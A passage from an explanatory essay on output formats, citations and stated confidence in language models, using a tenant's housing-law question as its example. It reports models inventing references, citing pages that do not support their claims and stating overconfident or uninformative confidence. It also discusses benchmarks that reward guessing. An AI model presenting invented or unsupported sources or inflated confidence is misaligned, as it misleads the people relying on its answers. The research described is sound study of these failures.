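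In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt, writing for dottxt, a company that sells software for structured output, objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for the two conditions. One of their JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with better prompts and got slightly higher scores with a mask than without one (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). dottxt has a commercial interest in that result, but Castillo also found the criticism compelling in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), while still holding the position in the title.

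Later studies measure the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of the mask that enforces it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with four formats. Among the six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Masks raised the share of well-formed answers from 56% to 92% without making the answers more accurate. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy from the request. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, still lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask forced it to write in XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

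Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that masking the answer can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, the reasoning and the expected format must be the same with and without the mask, and the format must allow the correct answer. Then

P(correct, with mask) = P(correct, without mask) / Z, with Z ≤ 1

Z is the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens at each step along the correct answer, multiplied across the steps. Blocking tokens at any of these steps makes Z smaller and the correct answer more likely. In the experiments, masks generally matched or beat free writing, with gains of up to 17.4% when the mask also excluded impossible answers, such as a five-letter answer to a puzzle that needs four letters. The proof doesn't cover the tenant's failed search, because the correct answer there is "no source found" and the format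 forbids it.

Other results are less favourable to masks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models and attributed most of the loss to the mask, which lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The request alone changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Three models is a small sample, but the 25.3-point drop suggests testing each model before turning on a mask.

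The length of the form also matters. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% on hard mathematics problems when asked for JSON, whereas Lee and colleagues, who used relatively simple schemas, saw no loss from JSON in the same model. Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the same form with no loss of accuracy. On harder problems, though, even a stronger model lost accuracy: Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, or seven fewer correct answers out of 133.

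Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and fill in the form afterwards. This recovered 80–87% of the lost accuracy in the two models that Fan's form had hurt most. When Lee and colleagues used a second pass to convert a free answer into the required format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, but the process used roughly twice as many tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proposed a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token that switches the mask on. Markers suit this approach because they are short and can follow the reasoning. The risk of forced citations is therefore a stronger objection to masking markers than worse reasoning is.

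### Drafting and checking

The last method checks complete drafts. The model writes an answer, and a checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects it, the model writes new drafts until one passes. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It guarantees that the reader sees only answers the checker has accepted.

If the drafts come from the original model, the released answers also follow the ideal distribution g exactly. Masking generally doesn't achieve this, because it works on one token at a time. Suppose the model begins its source line with "Section" 80% of the time and "I could not find" the other 20%. After "Section", it writes "41" 10% of the time and a number that isn't in the Norhaven code 90% of the time. A mask that blocks nonexistent sections takes effect only after the model has written "Section", so 80% of answers cite section 41, the rule on stairwell lighting. A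 checker with the same rule would reject 72 of every 100 drafts, leaving 8 that cite section 41 and 20 whose source line begins "I could not find". That second group would make up about 71% of the released answers.

Rejection sampling can waste many drafts. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts to contain the string "amazing". Their original model did this about once in 435 attempts. Their method, GUARD, raised the acceptance rate to 42% by first training a model to imitate g and then applying rejection sampling to its drafts. In a second experiment, stories with unhappy openings had to end happily, and GUARD raised acceptance from 0.5% to 31%. Asking for "amazing" in the prompt also raised the rate without any training, but the texts became more alike and the word tended to appear near the beginning.

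Kim and colleagues show why training helps, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate)

Here a′ is the trained model's distribution before checking, and g′ is the distribution of answers that pass. The first term on the right measures distortion and the second measures waste. Neither can be negative, so bringing the trained model closer to g limits both.

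All this assumes that the checker is right. A program can find the word "amazing" without error, but deciding whether section 14 supports a claim takes reading, and any reader makes mistakes. Suppose one draft in ten is sound, and the checker passes every sound draft and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 drafts, all 100 sound ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 unsound ones. About 31% of the 145 released answers are therefore unsound, even though the checker caught 95% of the unsound drafts. If half of the drafts had been sound, the same checker would have released 500 sound answers and 25 unsound ones, an unsound share of less than 5%. Prompting and training are therefore still useful when a checker must approve every answer, because they improve the drafts it receives.

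Retries help less than one might expect. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. The gain was about two-fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to repeat the same failure. Retries can also do harm when the model has no sound answer. If the search never found section 14 and every draft is unsound, each draft has a 5% chance of getting past the checker, and the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. A system that keeps trying until a draft passes will eventually give the tenant a bad answer, so it needs to decline to answer after a set number of attempts.

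## Required sources

Software can force an answer to end with a source line, but the line is useful only if the citation passes five tests. The table shows how a citation could fail each test, using the example claim that a Norhaven landlord must give 60 days' notice.

| What the citation needs | A citation that fails |
|---|---|
| The source exists | Section 999 of a code that stops at section 120 |
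| The reader can open it | A link to a page that the city has taken down |
| It is on the topic | Section 41, on stairwell lighting |
| It supports the claim | Section 16, on notice for a rent increase |
| It is reliable | A blog that says "60 days" and gives no basis for it |

A program can run the first two tests in seconds, but a person or another model has to read the source to test topic and support. Reliability depends on who published the source and how they know what they report. It has little to do with support, since the blog fully supports the claim whether or not it is reliable.

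### Support, influence and missing evidence

A source can support a sentence without being where the model got it. The model may have learned the 60-day rule from a tenants' forum during training, and cite section 14 because the search fetched it. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution looks for evidence E that makes "according to E, s" true for a statement s. Contributive attribution estimates how much part of the input affected the output, often by removing that part and measuring the change in the output's probability. Section 14 corroborates the answer "60", but if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.90 with section 14 in its input and 0.88 without it, the section contributed almost nothing.

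The tenant needs corroborating sources to check whether the rule really is 60 days. A developer tracing a wrong answer needs to know what contributed to it. Sourcing requirements normally cover only corroboration, so a model can fully comply without disclosing that the forum contributed to its answer.

Corroboration can also be incomplete. Suppose section 14 sets 60 days for "protected tenancies", and section 3 says that month-to-month tenancies are protected. An answer that cites only section 14 is correct, but the tenant can't confirm it from the citation. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure and distinguish it from response failure, where the answer is wrong and no sources could support it.

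One study measured citation failure separately from wrong answers. It gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each, kept only the correct answers, and counted how many of the necessary documents each model cited. When one document was enough, every model with at least three billion weights scored above 95%. When the answer needed a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2, the best model, cited 87% of the necessary documents and Llama 3.1 8B cited 54%. All the models tended to cite too few documents.

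### Citation recall and precision

Two measures summarise how well the citations in an answer support it. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose the tenant gets an answer with four statements:

| Statement | Citation | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
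| The landlord must give 60 days' notice. | Section 14 | Yes |
| The notice must be in writing. | Section 15 | Yes |
| The tenant can contest it within ten days. | Section 41 | No |
| The city fines landlords who give no notice. | None | |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%.

Either precision or recall is easy to raise if the other can fall. If the model cites only section 14, precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 25%. If it cites all 120 sections of the code for every statement, but only one section supports each statement, recall is 100% and precision is below 1%. A model can therefore meet a target for just one of these measures with poor citations.

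Published figures are often not comparable. A survey of 300 evaluation metrics by Schreieder and colleagues found that researchers use terms inconsistently. Some papers define recall as the share of sources in an answer key that the system found, which can heavily penalise a system for choosing different sources that are just as good. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a test of finding the paper a scholarly author cited, people succeeded 69.2% of the time and the paper's own automated system 68.1%. It also reports valid alternatives to the citations in the key.

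### How systems produce citations

Citing from memory needs no search tool, but nothing ensures that the work exists.

A model with retrieval can cite sources as it writes, for example by putting "[2]" after a sentence to point to the second document in its input. Software can confirm that document 2 exists, but the model still generates the number along with the rest of the text.

Post-hoc citation adds or checks sources on a finished draft, so it may accept a weak source for a sentence it should delete. Some systems instead choose the evidence before writing. Buchmann and Gurevych note that this method, like post-hoc citation by a language model, is slow because it calls the model several times.

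Any method that works from documents can include pointers to exact passages. Anthropic's API, for example, can return citations that identify the exact characters in a source document. A pointer saves the reader from searching a 40-page code for one sentence and makes a bad citation easier to spot. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that citations alone don't give users real access to the grounds for a claim. They say users must be able to see whether a source supports the specific claim, find out why the system selected that source, and contest the output if it is flawed. Pointers help with the first of these but do little for the other two.

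Saxena and colleagues compared same-pass and post-hoc citation on four sets of test questions. Besides the human ratings described earlier, they measured "correctness", which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P+R), and "coverage", the share of the answer key's citations that appear in the response. Here recall also means recall against an answer key. These are the results they highlight:

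| Test set | Same-pass: correctness | Same-pass: coverage | Post-hoc: correctness | Post-hoc: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 94% | 27% | 75% | 74% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which same-pass citation is more precise and post-hoc citation covers more. Their table shows this clearly only for FEVER. On ALCE, post-hoc citation scored higher on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness hardly differed. The definitions are also puzzling, because coverage sounds the same as recall, but a recall of 27% on FEVER would have limited correctness to at most 43%.

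Retrieval mattered more than whether the model added citations while writing or afterward. Adding retrieval to same-pass citation raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation with retrieval for high-stakes uses. That seems reasonable, though they used a small model and the advantage may differ in a more capable one.

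### Adding conditions to the prompt

Real requirements often ask for more than a source. A journal may want recent work, and a company may forbid its chatbot to discuss its training data. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested what such conditions do to references that models write from memory. They took 144 claims, 24 from each of six groups of academic fields, and phrased them as questions such as "What evidence supports...". Four models had to answer each with an academic paragraph and a reference list, under five conditions:

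- **Baseline:** exactly five references.
- **Date window:** five references, all published within a stated range of years.
- **Survey:** eight references, in a paragraph that sorts the work into three or four approaches.
- **Non-disclosure:** five references, and no claim to have access to memorised training documents.
- **Combined:** all of these conditions at once, with eight references.

The 2,880 runs produced 17,443 references. A program looked up each one in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of scholarly works, and scored the candidates it found with the formula

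s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement on the year and v the similarity of the journal or conference name. A score of at least 0.85 counted as existing and a score below 0.60 as fabricated. Anything between was unresolved. A reference with the right title and authors, a year that is off by one and the wrong journal scores 0.875, so it exists. A real title with the wrong authors and year scores at most 0.65 and stays unresolved.

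The table gives the share of references that the program classed as existing:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.381 | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Date window | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Survey | 0.475 | 0.203 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Non-disclosure | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.045 |
| Combined | 0.106 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

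No model scored above 0.475 under any condition. Of the single conditions, the date window lowered scores the most, cutting Claude Sonnet's from 0.381 to 0.119. Yet only 0.1% to 2.6% of references, depending on the model, had a year outside the window. The added rule therefore widened the gap between formal and substantive compliance.

It isn't clear that a date rule itself causes the harm. Every window ended in 2025 and the median window covered five years, so the condition also pushed the models towards recent work, which their weights cover worst. A window from 1990 to 2000 might do much less harm.

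In the survey condition, Claude Sonnet improved, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that it had enough real references to draw on. But Qwen dropped from 0.090 to 0.020, and the program classed 55% of its references as fabricated, the highest share in the study. The non-disclosure condition had little effect.

The existence rates are probably somewhat too low. Between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, and when Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand, 4 were real, 16 were fabricated and 15 were still unclear. Applying those proportions to all the unresolved references raises the best existence rate to about 0.52 and the fabricated share to between 33% and 75%, depending on the model and condition. The effects of the conditions do not change direction.

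These were older models without retrieval, so their results are weak evidence about current chatbots that search the web. The prompts also required an exact number of references, much like a form that doesn't allow empty fields. Models can probably still meet a checkable condition, such as a date, without having a real source. The biomedical test described earlier showed that newer models have this weakness when they can't search.

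### Why uncertainty signals miss invented citations

A developer might hope to catch invented references by measuring how uncertain the model is as it writes them. One measure is entropy, which is low when a single token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

If the model gives one section number a probability of 97% and another 3%, the entropy is about 0.2 bits. If it divides the probability equally among four numbers, the entropy is 2 bits.

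Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested entropy on four small models with 200 questions, half of which had no true answer. Overall, if one fabricated and one sound answer were picked at random, entropy would be higher for the fabricated answer about 76% of the time.

The signal reversed for citations, with invented references having lower entropy, meaning they were more predictable to the model, than real ones. Mason and Anand explain that "Smith et al., 2024" follows a familiar pattern, so a model can invent it fluently. A real reference contains particular details, such as an unusual surname, that are harder for the model to predict. A filter that flags high-entropy text would then flag real references more often than invented ones. Mason and Anand give no separate figure for citations, so it is hard to say how strong the reversal is or whether it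 occurs in large models.

The proposed remedy is to look the reference up. When a system could verify 30% of its answers, using entropy to choose which ones to verify gave 90.2% accuracy. Looking up references for the citation questions and using entropy for the rest gave 91.8%. The gain is small because few of the questions involved citations.

### Systems that search the web

Retrieval mostly solves the problem of missing sources, and the failures shift to support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models act as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with links. The models worked on 130 research questions. A program tested whether each link opened, and a judge model decided whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the specific claim. Six of the models scored as follows:

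| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Links in these reports nearly always lead to a relevant page, but for most of the models, the page supports the cited sentence about half the time. GPT-5.4 scored lower on support than the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than the older Opus 4.5. The three open-weight models mostly failed to produce a report with citations.

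When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar steps) from 2 to 150 for two of the models, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload, in which a model with many passages in its input mixes up which fact came from which page. A rule that demands more research or more sources could therefore lower the quality of citations.

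Some of the shortfall may come from the audit's method. When a citation followed several uncited sentences, the audit treated it as the source for all of them, which would unfairly lower the score if the citation applied only to the last one. The judge also failed any claim it could not classify clearly. These choices would affect long reports most, so they might explain part of the decline as models searched more. They are unlikely to explain why models scored so differently on the same questions.

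Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They split these into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but the page it cited described a flyby. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted each other.

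The true share is probably lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If all the claims that might rest on those pages were sound, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also often changed by the time the crawler reached them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result for health. In September 2026 they put 3,611 health questions to Google, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. After correcting for their checking program's errors, they estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, which would count against recall. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake,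 but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

Yet health was the best category in the study by Xu and colleagues, with only about 5% of claims unsupported. Part of the difference comes from the questions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are usually a few words long, while Agnoli and colleagues used questions from a test of medical conversations, averaging 44 words. The sample from Xu and colleagues also included only 74 health overviews. Agnoli and colleagues applied a stricter standard as well, looking for support in the pages attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it. The stricter standard is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking the link beside a sentence.

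Overviews were also more likely to lack citations when a mistake could do more harm. Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, cited nothing, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions.

An answer can be wrong even when its sources support it. When Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, accuracy had no relation to how well the citations supported the statements. An overview can repeat a poor page accurately, or give sound advice that its links don't contain. After testing chatbots on news, the company Forum AI said that answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were among the most likely to contain buried errors, according to a statement quoted in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Without the underlying figures,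 this claim is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish a pattern.

### Faithful citations to bad sources

A system can cite a source accurately and still mislead readers if it doesn't identify the source as partisan. For the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked seven chatbots about election topics involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The wording of 7.7% of the answers mentioned no source except a partisan site.

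NewsGuard sells source ratings, including a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits from the impression that chatbots choose sources badly. Its analysts also built the prompts around the sites in question, so 48.2% is not the rate for election questions in general. The ranking of chatbots is also uncertain because it is based on only 24 answers from each. ChatGPT cited partisan sites in 17 of its answers (70.8%) and Grok in 7 (29.2%).

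Reporters who don't sell ratings found similar problems. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT picked up a network of these sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those tested. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

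That citation passes four of the five tests. The Beacon exists, the link opens, the page is about the race, and it presumably praises McCann's plan. A checker that compares the claim with the source would approve the citation, however carefully it checked for support.

A sourcing requirement may even encourage such sites, because it makes being cited more valuable. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a voter guide that one man built with AI to influence chatbot answers. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides, but in a second round it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too.

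Chatbots are not always worse than search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test done with NewsGuard, found that AI answers cited state-controlled media at about the same rate as search results did, and that the chatbots repeated false claims less often. For Google's overviews, the comparison depends on how many of the top search results are included. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than the whole first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top three. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews favoured commercial publishers over academic and government ones, and that the overviews' sources scored lower than the top five results on four of six credibility criteria.

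A requirement could specify which sources are acceptable. This is easiest where an official source exists, though AI answers often omit even those. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six states and found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of responses and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. A rule that answers about registration deadlines must link to the state's own page would be simple to write and check. No such page exists for which candidate cares most about affordability, and whoever wrote a list of approved sources for that question would be acting as an official arbiter.

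## Stated confidence

A citation lets the Norhaven tenant check a claim, and a confidence level helps them decide whether to check it. A tenant might plan a move around the 60-day notice period if the claim is marked "Confidence: 90%", but should call the housing office first if it is marked "Confidence: 55%". Relying on these levels makes sense only if they are calibrated.

### Token probability, stated confidence and accuracy

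Suppose a model writes "60 days" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Researchers often combine these with a geometric mean, here √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. The model then writes "Confidence: 90%". When someone checks a few hundred similar answers against the city's code, 70% are right. Nothing in the way models generate text makes the token probability, the stated confidence and the accuracy agree.

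Software reads the token probability from the network's output, while the stated confidence is sampled text. Either can differ from the chance that the claim is true. For example, a model that always gives the right rule may split its probability between "60 days" and "sixty days", which makes each wording look doubtful. Asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree can avoid this problem. If 12 of 20 replies give 60 days and 8 give 30, the model's confidence in 60 days is about 60%, whatever number it states. Estimates from the model's probabilities or from repeated sampling are often called internal confidence.

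A model can have accurate token probabilities and still state falsehoods without expressing doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a well-calibrated model should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. The model then picks one, and the reader sees "born on 8 March" without that probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains none. In their idealised setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

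### Measuring calibration

If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are correct, it was overconfident by 30 percentage points on those answers. Ten answers is a small sample, but a calibrated model would get six or fewer right in only about one in 80 such groups.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps over all of a model's answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins, and compute

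ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. If the model also gave ten answers at 60% and five of those were correct, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The Brier score applies to single answers. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the ten answers above average 0.33. If the model had stated 60% on all ten, they would have averaged 0.24.

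A chatbot can easily have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two chatbots each get 60 of 100 questions right. One states 60% confidence every time. The other states 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second chatbot's stated confidence helps a reader tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

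| | Always states 60% | States 90% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Both chatbots are perfectly calibrated, but the one that always states 60% is in effect giving a blanket notice, because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A law or contract that required only a low ECE would accept that chatbot.

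ECE also doesn't measure how many falsehoods a model produces. A model could be wrong every time, state 0% confidence every time and have no calibration error, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the 2025 paper published in *Nature*. In practice, models are mostly overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Kalai and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for most models, when every model got fewer than 30% of the questions right. A model that is right 15% of the time would have to state roughly 85% confidence or more to have such a large error.

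### Scoring rules that reward accurate confidence

The Brier score has a property that makes it useful for training as well as for measurement. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore gets the lowest penalty by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

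Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% but only 0.40 for stating 100%. Training a model on that rule would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

Ordinary training has a related problem, because developers typically give reasoning models a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer gets no more than a mistake. Training on preferences between answers can also cause overconfidence. Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that this training raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of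 9.3 points in four families of small open models, while accuracy hardly changed. Much of that looks repairable, because adjusting a single temperature parameter brought calibration error back to about its previous level.

### Training with a scoring rule

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier score to the confidence number itself. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". Instead of sampling a number, the software reads the probability w(i) that the model gives to each number i from 0 to 100, and computes

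loss = Σ w(i) × (y − i/100)²

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to "90" and 0.3 to "50", and the answer is wrong. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64, and training moves probability towards lower numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Nobody has to supply a correct confidence level for each question, since the method only needs to know whether the answer was right.

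They trained three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and tested them on that and four other sets. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. ECE changed little on some sets. For example, Qwen stayed at 0.13 on school arithmetic.

Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together, using reinforcement learning. The reward is

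y − (q − y)²

An answer with probability p of being right, stated at its true confidence, scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. It could avoid the calibration penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, but that would score exactly 0. This result depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which is also a proper rule, an honest answer at 60% confidence would score about −0.07 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

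The table compares a small Qwen model before training, after training on correctness alone, and after training with the calibration reward. All the training used HotpotQA, with some of the relevant passages removed so that the model could not always work out the answer.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
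| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly removed the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. A question about Norhaven's housing code is likely to be unfamiliar, so a developer can't assume that a good score on a standard test means the confidence stated to the tenant will be reliable.

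Training can also produce something close to the constant 60%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after calibration training, models mostly state the same few confidence values for both right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one cause. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence levels it happens to sample, so if it always writes 90% or 95%, it is never rewarded for writing 40%.

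Moon found an extreme case with a different training method. Two of three trained versions of OLMo 3 7B stated 29% confidence on about 99% of their answers. That was close to the original model's accuracy, which was roughly a third. Stating 29% almost every time improved the Brier score but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 14 different values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes reading the confidence from inside the network instead of having the model write it, and reports the best accuracy and calibration in its tests on mathematics and code. Software could then print the number next to the claim.

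### Confidence targets

Tests influence what developers train for, and most tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing can raise a score but can't lower it. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing a confidence target t into each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the average score for giving it is

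p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the target.

At t = 0.75, a mistake costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this target as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

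The choice of target can reverse a ranking. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA, without stating any penalty. The last three columns apply the formula to their results, in points per 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21 | −56 | −210 |
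| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16 | −5 | −46 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, despite making nearly four times as many mistakes as the other model. It scores much lower under any meaningful penalty for mistakes, although both models would have scored better at t = 0.5 or 0.75 by never answering.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams, and researchers had already used them on models. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question, because a model can't adjust to a rule it hasn't seen, and that it should be used in the benchmarks developers already compete on. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a wrong answer below no answer, but it also doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Users rarely specify this either, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary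 tests have the advantage of looking more like real use.

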